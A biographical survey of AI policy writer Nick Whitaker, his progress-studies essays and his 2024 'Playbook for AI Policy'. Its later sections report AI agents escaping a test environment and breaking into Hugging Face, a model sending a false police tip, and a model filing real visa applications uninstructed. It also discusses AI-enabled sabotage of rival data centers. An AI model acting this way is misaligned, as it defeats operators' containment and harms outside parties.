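# Nick Whitaker's career from Works in Progress to AI policy

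## Education, Works in Progress and the move into AI policy

Nick Whitaker is an editor and policy writer who works on artificial intelligence at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York. In 2020 he helped found Works in Progress, a magazine about economic growth and human progress. His main publication on AI is "A Playbook for AI Policy", a July 2024 report with recommendations for the US government. He belongs to a movement that wants technology to advance faster, but he wants the government to treat AI systems with military uses much as it treats other military technology.

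### Brown, Hudson and a first grant

According to his Manhattan Institute staff biography, *Nick Whitaker*, he graduated from Brown University with honors in philosophy and a specialization in logic and language, and held a summer fellowship at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington that works mainly on foreign and defense policy. The biography also lists a fellowship at RAND and his current post as a fellow (a researcher or writer attached to a think tank, often alongside other work). It gives no year for the degree, the fellowships or his appointment.

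In March 2020, "Nicholas Whitaker of Brown" appeared in *Emergent Ventures winners, seventh cohort* (2020), a list on Marginal Revolution, the blog that the economist Tyler Cowen co-writes. Cowen founded Emergent Ventures, which the Niskanen Center's *Tyler Cowen* describes as a fellowship and grant program for social entrepreneurs whose ideas could grow to a large scale. Whitaker's grant was for general career development "in the area of Progress Studies". The entry does not state the amount or whether he was still a student.

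Progress studies is a movement that studies what raises living standards and how to raise them further. Clara Collier, of the magazine Asterisk, and Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, compare it with effective altruism, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier traces both movements to a mix of Californian technologists and policy-minded economists, and says both believe that technology shapes the human condition more than anything else. Crawford argues that effective altruists tend to think progress will continue whatever anyone does, while his own side thinks it is fragile and depends on people to keep it going.

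### Works in Progress

Whitaker started the magazine in the same year as his grant. One of his co-founders was Saloni Dattani, a health researcher with a doctorate in psychiatric genetics, whom Works in Progress lists as a founding editor. Another was very probably Ben Southwood, a British housing researcher who is now executive editor. The newsletter's introduction, *About*, describes an unnamed founder in terms that match Southwood's posts at the think tanks Create Streets and Policy Exchange.

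The magazine's motto is "new and underrated ideas to improve the world", and it covers economic growth, cities, medical research, energy, transport, the history of technology, and metascience (the study of how science works). Its most popular articles include pieces on the effects of housing shortages, why Japan has such good railways, and whether classical statues were as garish as modern reconstructions suggest. The editors' list of the magazine's subjects includes technology but not AI.

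By September 2021 Emergent Ventures had given Works in Progress an award under the heading "Liberalism 2.0", according to the author's note in The American Spectator's *Nick Whitaker*. This award was separate from the personal grant of March 2020. In 2022 the magazine joined the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Managing Editor*, a job advertisement, describes the magazine as a quarterly about scientific, technological and economic progress.

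Works in Progress began as a website of essays and now also sells subscriptions to a print edition. It publishes shorter notes alongside the long articles, including book reviews and a diary from Washington. Its newsletter also carries podcasts, roundups of links and chapters of Stewart Brand's book on maintenance. The magazine's current masthead lists thirteen staff, with Sam Bowman as editor in chief.

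Whitaker is not among the thirteen. His Manhattan Institute biography still describes him, in the present tense, as "an editor and founder". Most likely he has stopped editing and the biography is out of date, but neither it nor the masthead mentions a departure. The newsletter's editors still count his article on the history of the home espresso machine among its classics.

### Coffee, kitchens and Covid

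That article, *In pursuit of decent coffee*, opens with Whitaker's claim that kitchen appliances have changed little in fifty years and that the microwave was the last great one. He considers the espresso machine an exception, and he spends most of the article explaining why.

The first home machine to sell widely, the La Pavoni Europiccola of 1961, had a hand-operated lever. It could make excellent coffee, but it could also burn the user. Manufacturers then focused on convenience. In 1985 Saeco released a machine that ground the beans and brewed at the press of a button, and in 1986 Nestlé followed with Nespresso and its sealed capsules. Meanwhile, specialty shops began to roast their beans more lightly to bring out the flavor of a region or a single farm. Light roasts exposed a fault in the smaller versions of café machines that many enthusiasts had bought. The pumps in those machines jump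 straight to nine bars of pressure, which can break up the packed coffee, so that water runs through the cracks and the drink turns sour. A lever avoids this problem by building pressure slowly.

So the old machine had already solved a problem that the newer ones brought back. Whitaker's hero is John Buckman, whose company Decent Espresso built a machine with a tablet on top that lets users program pressure, flow and temperature over the course of a shot. Owners write and share recipes, and an astrophysicist who studies coffee uses the machine for research. Whitaker admires how a better tool became a platform that many people could use to discover new things. His causal claims have less support. He suspects that instructional videos made people willing to buy machines that were harder to use, but admits that nobody has studied the question.

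He mentions in passing that he had written about kitchens before. The earlier piece is most likely *Better eats*, a Works in Progress essay that grants that appliances have stagnated but argues that food kept getting better because cooks had new ideas, recipes and techniques. Economists call these intangible capital, meaning non-physical assets that raise what people can produce. Whitaker returned to the idea that knowledge drives improvement even when hardware does not change in his later comments on AI.

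His article of September 22, 2021 for The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, deals with government and has the sharper tone of an opinion column. He opens by charging that weeks passed before anyone acknowledged Covid-19 as a problem, that the public was told there was no reason to close borders, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lied about masks. He complains that scientific institutions failed when people needed them. Whitaker has also written for Quillette, an online magazine of essays and opinion.

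### *The Crux* and the question of AI

Whitaker's move from growth to AI is easiest to follow in a series of three essays from late 2021. He explains in *Sequences* that he wrote them during a fall of independent research, with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up to pay for work on humanity's long-run prospects. He published the last one, *The crux: collaboration* (2021), on his blog, High Modernism, on December 14.

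The series answers a question from Crawford. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford pictures humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Everyone agrees that faster is better as long as the car does not crash. People who worry about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent collapse) think the car is out of control and want a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down and want to speed it up again.

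In the second essay of *The Crux*, Whitaker replies that much of the quarrel is about mood and emphasis, and that where a real argument exists, his own side is losing it. He argues that if humanity could last for millions of years, avoiding extinction matters so much that the growth rate of the next few centuries hardly counts. If the world ends next year, growth is worthless too, because its returns need time to compound. In his view, raising the growth rate makes the most sense for a species that is doomed but has a few centuries left.

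For that middle case, he uses a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Survival becomes less likely than not after roughly 690 years, close to the 600 to 700 years that Cowen had given as humanity's life expectancy in a talk at Stanford. Whitaker doubts that many progress advocates would be content with such a future. He thinks most would like a civilization that spreads through the galaxy, and so ought to care about getting there safely.

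Whitaker considers two replies they could make. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then known for work on growth and risk, had argued that economic growth carries humanity through a dangerous period into a safer one. Whitaker answers that even if this is right, it is no reason to object to some people starting on safety early. The other reply is that effective altruists let tiny chances of enormous payoffs govern their lives, as in Pascal's wager, where a small chance of heaven or hell is supposed to settle whether to believe in God. To test this reply, Whitaker imagines two sets of policies. Under one, the economy grows by 1 percent a year and humanity has a 2 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years. Under the other, growth is 2.5 percent and the chance is 1 percent. Because survivors would go on to found a vast and lasting civilization, the slower, safer policy has a much higher expected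 value. But under either one humanity most likely dies out, and people would have lived better in the meantime with faster growth. The choice depends on how small a chance one may ignore, which Whitaker does not claim to know.

He then considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at cognitive tasks across domains. He sorts possible futures by whether AGI is likely within a century and whether alignment (making such a system pursue what people want) is likely. If both are likely, he argues, growth will come anyway and the progress advocate can relax. If AGI is likely and alignment is not, the effective altruists "have simply won the argument", and money and talent should go to preventing disaster. The progress movement as it stood in 2021 makes sense to him only if AGI is far off, and even then he sees no case for taking resources away from AI safety.

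A weakness of the scheme is its definition of "likely". Whitaker counts an outcome as likely once its probability is high enough to take seriously, which for him may be as low as a few percent. This works well enough for the arrival of AGI, which he can treat as likely both on surveys of experts, who put the chance by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, and on a far more cautious estimate of about 20 percent by Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy. But if the same threshold applied to alignment, a 20 percent chance of success would put the reader in the quadrant where there is nothing to worry about, which Whitaker can hardly have meant.

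Whitaker criticized progress advocates, himself included, for not spending enough time deciding what they thought about AGI. He said they preferred to talk about the industrial revolution because plenty of other people were talking about AI. He wrote that if AI will decide long-run growth, it "might be the only important thing."

This did not make him an orthodox effective altruist. He was most sympathetic to the view that concern for the far future is philosophically right but a poor guide to action, so people do better to work on the specific problems in front of them. In the closing essay of *The Crux*, he looks for problems both movements could share, such as cheap clean energy and faster vaccines. He also proposes a research team from the progress side to study how to set better norms for risky technologies, including AI, and how wealth and good institutions could deal with dangers as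 they emerge.

### RAND, the Manhattan Institute and two lessons

Whitaker's next known role was as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that grew out of work for the US Air Force and still does much of its research for the government. The dates of the fellowship are not public. The only public description of his work there is "tech policy", which a podcast host used when introducing him in an interview for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The fellowship had ended by the time of that interview, which came after the Playbook. His biography at the Manhattan Institute, which also publishes the magazine City Journal, does not give the date of his appointment, but he was writing for the institute by July 2024.

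On the podcast, the host asked what progress studies had taught Whitaker that mattered for AI policy, and he gave two answers. The first was about economic growth. Countries that already use the best technology available cannot grow by copying others, so economists usually hold that their growth has to come from new ideas. Ideas come from people, often with the help of tools. An AI system that could think up ideas and put them to use would remove that dependence on people, and so AI "could become the single biggest driver of economic growth and progress". The argument applies to what he called the complete notion of AI, and not to software that only speeds up routine work, which would be another useful tool.

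His second lesson was that technology has no built-in purpose. The same invention can improve lives and serve in war, and societies rely on government and civil society to turn it to good ends. Anyone deciding how to deploy a new technology therefore has to weigh the full range of its effects. His 2021 essays showed a similar concern with institutions. On the podcast, he also emphasized the question of which country gets to AGI first, which he had set aside in a footnote to *The Crux* for simplicity. He wants the United States to lead, so that it can set the terms on which the world uses AGI and has time to develop it carefully.

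Whitaker's move into AI policy brought a new vocabulary. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whitaker pointed out that stealing them differs from stealing a bomb's blueprints, because a thief with the weights has the finished system and does not need to build it. Export controls are rules on which goods, software and knowledge may go to which foreign buyers. For AI systems with military uses, he would have them forbid companies from selling the weights to a hostile government or letting that government use the model over the internet.

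## A Playbook for AI Policy, July 2024

*A Playbook for AI Policy* (Whitaker, 2024) starts from the premise that AI will probably become the most important military technology. Whitaker expects it to multiply the size of armed forces through autonomous weapons, plan operations as well as top generals, and speed up weapons research. He draws two aims from this, which he admits conflict. The United States has to stay ahead of its rivals, above all China, which means helping its AI companies build. It also has to stop those companies from endangering national security, for instance by letting a foreign government steal a model or by releasing one whose dangers they have not noticed.

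Whitaker worries that a company could easily release a model without noticing that it can help build weapons of mass destruction. Scaling laws predict how a model's general performance improves with its size, training data and computing power, but not which tasks it will do better. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, played chess much better than people had expected. Whitaker accepts that early studies found the models of the time no more useful for building such weapons than a web search.

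He would leave most AI alone. A narrow system does one job, such as translating or detecting breast cancer, and he thinks existing law can handle the few that need rules. He wants scrutiny for narrow systems with military or intelligence uses and for the strongest general models. By April 2024, lawmakers had introduced more than 680 state and federal AI bills, many of which he considered too broad. He hoped early, narrow federal action would leave little need for them.

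In 2025 some members of Congress tried to pause state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal research group LawAI, concludes that any new pause would probably have to come with substantive federal policy, which is closer to the bargain Whitaker had in mind.

### Secrets and export rules

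The first of the Playbook's four principles is that the United States must keep and extend its lead, and Whitaker begins with security at the leading labs. He thinks algorithmic secrets matter more than model weights, although much of the debate concerns the theft of weights. These secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. A thief could use them to train stronger models, but could do little to improve a model with only its stolen weights. Whitaker expects that guarding these secrets would hold rivals back more than the export controls on advanced chips do.

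As evidence, Whitaker cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. He infers that stealing two years of improvements could easily produce a tenfold gain. At that rate, two years would bring 2.67 halvings, or a gain of about 6.3 times, which is somewhat less than he claims but would still be a large advantage for a rival.

Whitaker turns for protection to export law, which has two main branches. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technology developed for military use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" technology, commercial products that also have defense uses. Whitaker thinks ITAR is a poor fit for AI labs because it limits work on controlled technology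 to "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, and the labs depend on foreign researchers. It also does little about hacking, which he considers a greater danger than disloyal employees, although the only theft case he describes involves a Google engineer accused of taking more than 500 files.

He would therefore have BIS write new rules under the EAR requiring companies whose models have substantial military uses to meet or exceed Special Publication 800-171. This is a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cybersecurity standard for government contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. It offers modest protection against foreign intelligence services, and NIST publishes a supplement, 800-172, for organizations that face such attackers. In the Center for AI Policy interview *Nick Whitaker on AI Policy Principles*, he treated 800-171 as a first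 step, with requirements that would tighten as models improved.

Whitaker also wants BIS to have clear authority over two activities that chip controls don't cover: foreign companies renting American computing power through the cloud, as the Chinese company iFlytek did, and American developers giving their models away. He would have BIS wait to use this authority, because foreign developers who train on American servers depend on them and are easier for the government to monitor. BIS would step in once tests showed that a model had powerful weapons capabilities, or that someone could easily add them.

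In *The Present and Future of AI Policy*, a City Journal interview from the summer of 2024, Whitaker opposed banning open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. He argued that even with their safeguards removed, these models gave about as much help with making a chemical or biological weapon as Google did.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempting openly published ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply.

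### Foreign talent and open research

The Playbook's case for immigration rests on the same competition. About two-thirds of doctoral students in American AI and machine-learning programs come from abroad, and most of them stay to work. But the two main green-card categories for highly skilled workers admit only about 80,000 people a year, including spouses and children, and no more than 7 percent can come from any one country. Whitaker cites a projection that an Indian applicant with an advanced degree would wait 150 years.

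He would exempt leading researchers in critical technologies from these caps and their employers from the limit on H-1B work visas. He would also have officials decide the final application within 45 days. The best AI researchers could then get a green card in under six months. Applicants from adversary countries would face thorough security vetting. Work visa policy has since become more restrictive. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad.

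These proposals are in tension with the export rules. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If BIS controlled algorithmic secrets, a lab might need a license before a Chinese employee could read its code. Whitaker asks BIS to consider the labs' dependence on foreign talent but does not explain how. His immigration plan would solve much of the problem, though he does not make the connection. Permanent residents are exempt from this part of the EAR, so a researcher who passed the vetting and got a green card within six months could then work without a license. Until then, the lab would have to wait or apply for one.

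The conflict with open research is harder to settle. In the City Journal interview, Whitaker said the labs had published most of their research until 2022, which was one reason the leading models were about equally good. American companies had learned from one another's papers, and so had everyone else. He told the Center for AI Policy that lab employees should not be free to publish the secrets behind models with military uses. By then the labs were keeping more of their work private for commercial reasons, so such a rule would hold back less open research than it would have a few years earlier. But Whitaker also wants more public research on how to control and understand AI, some of which could help a rival train better models. He does not say who would decide what researchers may publish.

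### Power and chips

Whitaker wants companies to train advanced models in the United States, where foreign spying is harder, and he expects this to take far more electricity. He forecasts that the power needed for a single state-of-the-art training run will grow tenfold every two years, starting from 10 megawatts in 2022. He credits this forecast to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

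| Year | Power for one training run | Whitaker's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | the Hoover Dam or a nuclear plant |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | a small state |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 25 percent of US energy production |

The last comparison holds only for electricity. The United States generates roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 480 gigawatts, and 100 gigawatts would be 21 percent of that average.

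The largest AI data centers of 2026 have a capacity on the order of a gigawatt, close to Whitaker's forecast for that year. However, his forecast was for the power that a single training run would draw, and a site may split its computers between several runs and the work of answering users. A developer can also spread one run over several sites. The capacity of the largest data centers therefore doesn't show whether any single run used that much power. To reach 100 gigawatts by 2030, a run would need about a hundred times the power of a one-gigawatt site.

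Whitaker proposes deregulating all energy sources, from solar and wind to nuclear and gas, and speeding up permits for data centers. He is especially hopeful about shale, noting that US petroleum production grew by 7.9 percent a year between 2009 and 2019. Petroleum generates very little American electricity, so he presumably means natural gas. Even at that rate, output would take about nine years to double, while he forecasts that the power demand of a single training run will rise tenfold in two years.

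Federal policy has since moved closer to his proposals. A July 2025 executive order aimed to speed up federal permits for data centers and, according to the AI Now Institute, directed the Commerce Department to support qualifying projects financially. There is no evidence that the Playbook influenced the order, and similar ideas were already circulating. Before the 2024 election, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* reported that allies of Trump were drafting an order to review "burdensome regulations" on AI and secure AI systems against foreign adversaries.

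Whitaker argues that the government was obstructing its own chip program. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes semiconductor plants, but federal money triggers an environmental review that can delay construction by two years or more. He proposes exempting the plants from this review, removing the law's diversity provisions and directing the grants toward advanced AI chips. In October 2024, President Biden signed a law that exempted many of the projects from environmental review.

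### Tests for the strongest models

The second principle concerns threats from hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Its main tool is evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, including what harm it could help cause. Whitaker would require them only for models above a compute threshold, meaning those trained with more than a set amount of computation. He takes his threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. A data center performing 10^20 operations a second would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach that threshold. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower.

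A model that crossed the threshold would only have to undergo tests. The developer and the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would check whether the model could help build weapons of mass destruction, assist military operations, persuade people better than humans can, or survive and spread on its own. If the tests showed that the model was a significant military asset, it would be subject to export controls.

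Whitaker would review the threshold regularly and exempt models trained with around 10^27 operations from testing if they proved to pose too little risk. He describes only raising the threshold, but his argument about algorithmic secrets implies that it may also need to fall. If better algorithms halve the necessary computing power every nine months, then two years after someone trains a dangerous model with 10^26 operations, another developer could match it with about 1.6 × 10^25 without having to test it.

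President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for national security risks. Whitaker had a similar focus on security, but he wanted the tests to be mandatory.

OpenAI later came to support mandatory testing. In September 2026 it asked Congress to require evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also endorsed a plan for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The administration preferred cooperation. On September 29 it announced an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working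 with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

An attacker who got instructions for a biological weapon from a model would still need DNA, which several companies make to order. Whitaker would also use conditions on federal research grants and purchases to make these companies screen their orders and check who their customers are. The Biden White House had issued a similar framework for federally funded research in April 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

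### Incident reporting

In 2024 Whitaker wanted mandatory reports whenever an AI system caused or could cause major harm, acted autonomously in unintended ways, or deceived its users. Most of his examples of AI incidents were comic, such as a driverless taxi that drove off after the police pulled it over and a Microsoft chatbot that told some users it loved them. The rules would be strictest for frontier models and for AI in sensitive areas such as law enforcement. He modeled the proposal on a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack, although that requirement was not yet in force because the agency in charge had not issued the final rule.

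Two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks.

Congress had begun to consider reporting rules before the Hugging Face breach. A House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). After the breach, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down risky models. The act would also make companies report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*.

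The White House moved faster. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this and voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Whitaker had wanted CISA and NIST's AI institute to write the standards together. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near-misses, much as Whitaker's definition included possible harm. The resemblance is close, but no public source traces the guidance to the Playbook.

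A 72-hour deadline would not prevent every long delay. In one case that Hoefer recounts, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If the clock starts when a company discovers an incident, the deadline would have allowed most of that delay.

### Government expertise and human dignity

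The third principle is that the government needs more officials who understand AI, and many of these proposals depend on them. In his 2025 budget, President Biden requested $65 million for AI programs at the Commerce Department, including the AI Safety Institute. Whitaker wanted funding on the scale of the British institute's, which he put at about £100 million a year, roughly twice Biden's request.

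He also wanted to pay AI specialists at least 30 percent above the federal scale. The government had just approved hiring them at grades worth about $51,000 to $160,000, and a 30 percent increase would have raised that range to about $66,000 to $208,000. He put the average private-sector salary for an AI engineer at $200,000. In December 2025 the federal personnel office announced a two-year program for about 1,000 technologists, with salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

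Whitaker proposed at least $100 million for a national pool of computing power for academic researchers, who cannot afford to train large models. Biden's budget included $30 million for this, while OpenAI spent about $100 million to train GPT-4 alone. If the pilot succeeded, its funding would grow to $1 billion within two years. Whitaker also proposed that NIST standardize the labs' scaling policies, in which each company sets out what it will do if a new model proves dangerous.

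The fourth principle, protecting human dignity, contains the few rules he wanted for ordinary uses of AI. He urged the federal government to consider banning nonconsensual deepfake pornography. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. It does not punish people who make such images but keep them private.

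Whitaker would allow AI in political advertising but require campaigns to disclose it, and the Federal Election Commission would enforce the rule. The commission declined to write new rules on AI in September 2024. He thought AI's effect on jobs was too uncertain for government action and asked only for yearly reports from the White House's economists. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that the Department of Labor study the subject regularly.

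### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published the most detailed criticism of the Playbook. Phib reproduces his review in *Zvi on A Playbook for AI Policy at the Manhattan Institute*. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the proposals and points out that they are stricter than they look. Under them, a company could not publish the weights of a dangerous model, because that would amount to exporting them. SB 1047, a California bill that many in the industry were then fighting, by contrast required only internal testing. He found it remarkable that Tyler Cowen, who opposes such oversight, had linked to the report.

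Mowshowitz objects to the reasoning behind the proposals. Whitaker worries about what other people might do with AI, such as a foreign army or a terrorist with a capable model. Mowshowitz is more worried about AI that speeds up its own development, and about people handing over control under competitive pressure. He says the Playbook takes the arrival of AGI seriously in its first half, but in its second half makes policy for a world in which AI remains a tool. He concedes that both sets of fears lead to much the same measures for now, but argues that officials who adopt them for national security may not understand what the precautions are for, and may drop them while racing ahead with the rest.

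Whitaker does not seem to have answered the review directly. In the City Journal interview, he called the risk of unintended behavior real but accused AI safety advocates of "myopia" about losing control of AI. He said this had led them to neglect the balance of power between states and the effects on jobs. He presented the Playbook as a third way between them and the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He thought the accelerationists underestimated how much AI could change things.

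Mowshowitz overstates his case a little. Whitaker does want tests for whether a model can survive and spread on its own, reports of unintended autonomous behavior, and money for research on controlling advanced systems. But he proposes little for a model that fails those tests. Export controls keep it from foreign buyers but don't affect its behavior at home, where he asks only for "further planning" on safe deployment. In 2026 an Anthropic model meant to practice on a copy of a government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. No enemy had stolen the model or told it to do this, and requiring an export license would not have prevented it.

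## Articles, interviews and roles since the report

In the second half of 2024, Whitaker explained and extended the Playbook in two long podcast interviews. In the first, published by City Journal (2024) on August 15, Jordan McGillis mostly asked him to explain his ideas. The Center for AI Policy published the second in November. Its host, Jakub Kraus, challenged his ideas and repeatedly asked what would happen after the United States built AGI. Whitaker also wrote an article for City Journal, *Keeping on the Cutting Edge*.

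### A bargain over energy and security

McGillis asked Whitaker what he would tell the president and the cabinet. Whitaker combined two proposals from the Playbook, more energy and better security at the labs, into a deal. The government would reform permitting and open federal land to energy producers. In return, AI companies would protect their systems against spies. He thought only a few companies needed to sign, mainly Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Meta and the French company Mistral.

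He wanted the trade because AI companies were considering data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where they could get power more easily than at home. He told City Journal that some of their possible partners there had ties to China, and he feared that models vital to American security could end up in Chinese hands. But the Trump administration later backed a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in May 2025, and OpenAI joined the project the same month.

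The government would probably struggle to enforce the bargain, because faster permits for everyone would also help a company that neglected its security. It could attach conditions only to specific favors, such as a lease on federal land. The Playbook would make security compulsory through export rules anyway, so the bargain makes most sense as a way to win the companies' political support.

### The case for an American lead

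Whitaker told Kraus that he did not know whether the race would end once someone built AGI. He still wanted the United States to get there first, so that it could set the rules and take its time. He trusted it with the rules because he thinks it has broadly spread liberal values. He feared that in a close race with China, developers might ignore the problem of controlling what they build.

Kraus questioned the timing. He thought the lead over China could be months or years, and that AI was starting to speed up its own development. Amazon had said its coding assistant saved 4,500 developer-years of work, and Google was using AI to help design chips. If AI packed two centuries of technological change into a few years, the world could become unstable while other countries were still catching up.

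Whitaker replied that rivals could not catch up just by deciding to race, because the leading companies and most of the talent were in the United States. This advantage would last only if nobody stole the technology, so he told the Center for AI Policy that securing the labs was the top priority for the next year. He worried about North Korea and independent hackers as well as China.

That is a reasonable answer to the danger of a rival overtaking the United States, but Kraus had asked about the upheaval that might come even if no rival did. In August Whitaker had judged the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be within about 25 percent of one another. A company that paused to study a worrying model would therefore lose ground to its American competitors, even if China were years behind. The government would have to slow all the leading companies together to turn the national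 lead into time for safety work, and Whitaker did not propose a way to do that.

The gap soon appeared to be at the short end of Kraus's range. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests. OpenAI had first shown o1 about four months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its methods. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek had learned from those models without needing to steal their weights.

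### Stopping rival projects

Whitaker also thought the leader could use AI to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. After 1945, he said, the United States could have remained the only nuclear power by attacking every country that tried to build a bomb, but no sane person would have accepted the deaths this would have caused. AI systems expert at hacking might instead break into foreign data centers and shut down the training of advanced models "without any deaths". He cited as a precedent Stuxnet, a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

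Stuxnet is a weak precedent for a lasting ban. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. In June 2025, fifteen years after the worm was discovered, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An attack on a data center might also cause only a delay. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can restart an interrupted run from the last one. To do lasting damage, an attacker would have to destroy the copies or the hardware, or spoil the model without anyone noticing. Repeated delays could still be very valuable to a country that needed a few more months.

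*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, also treats sabotage as a central tool, but one that every major power would use. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those fail, physical attacks on its data centers. This threat should make governments hesitate to try.

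Whitaker sees sabotage as a way to protect an American lead, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see it as a reason no country can safely pursue a monopoly. Whitaker assumes that the country with the best AI will also have the best cyber weapons. But China would not need better models than America's to cut the power to a data center or recruit one of its engineers. An open attempt to stay permanently ahead and dictate the rules could provoke such attacks. But the theory of mutual sabotage requires governments to know how close their rivals are to a breakthrough, and a mistaken guess could start a conflict.

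Whitaker would let other countries develop AGI for civilian purposes, under rules set by the leader, and prohibit only military projects. Nuclear inspectors can make a similar distinction by measuring how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the distinction is much harder to draw with a general AI model. The Playbook calls for scrutiny of the strongest general models because the same system can serve civilian and military ends. Whitaker did not tell Kraus how an inspector would distinguish a civilian project from a military one.

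### Cheaper computing and nuclear close calls

Kraus took the nuclear comparison further. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but he thought AI would be harder to contain. Each dollar buys more computing power every year, and developers can train small, cheap models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation. People can also pass on an algorithm by describing it aloud.

Whitaker accepted that secrets would spread and costs would fall. He told the Center for AI Policy that the first country with AGI could use its early advantage to establish norms for those that followed. His own figures imply that it would have to act soon. In August he had said that better algorithms had made GPT-4 roughly ten times cheaper to use than at its release. In the Playbook, he cites a rate for image recognition at which the computing power needed for training halves every nine months. If the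 same rate applied to general models, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million five years later, even without cheaper chips.

A government can watch and perhaps disable a few enormous data centers, but it could hardly do the same to every organization with a million dollars to spend. By then, the norms would need willing support from most countries. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty won such support partly by promising help with civilian nuclear power, and offering access to civilian AGI might work similarly. Whitaker did not discuss what the United States would offer other countries in return for following its rules.

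Kraus then asked whether such an order could be stable. During several nuclear close calls, he said, a single person seemed to be all that prevented escalation. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. AGI might bring several new dangers at once, including engineered diseases, swarms of armed drones and tools for deceiving world leaders. Kraus thought someone was likely to work out how to build them over the decades.

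Whitaker replied that the allied countries with AGI should first invest in defense. They could develop vaccines against a wide range of possible biological weapons, and missile and drone defenses like Israel's Iron Dome. These would protect them against countries whose AI was powerful but behind the frontier. For the most advanced systems, he relied on familiar institutions. The US military and international courts would use AGI, and countries would continue to use diplomacy, arbitration and insurance. He agreed that such a world would be precarious, but compared it to the present, when two or three countries can already destroy the world. He worried most about change too rapid for a new balance to form.

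The defenses are Whitaker's best reply, because they would still be useful after the secrets had spread. They would not stop someone from deceiving a president, though, and testing vaccines and building interceptors takes time. The comparison with today's world is a weaker reply, since Kraus's complaint was that today's world has survived partly by luck. Whitaker had himself shown in *The Crux* how small yearly risks add up over centuries. By the same method, a world with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a century without one. Institutions that merely kept the risk at that level would probably fail eventually, so they would have to reduce it, and Whitaker did not explain how AGI would help courts and diplomats do so.

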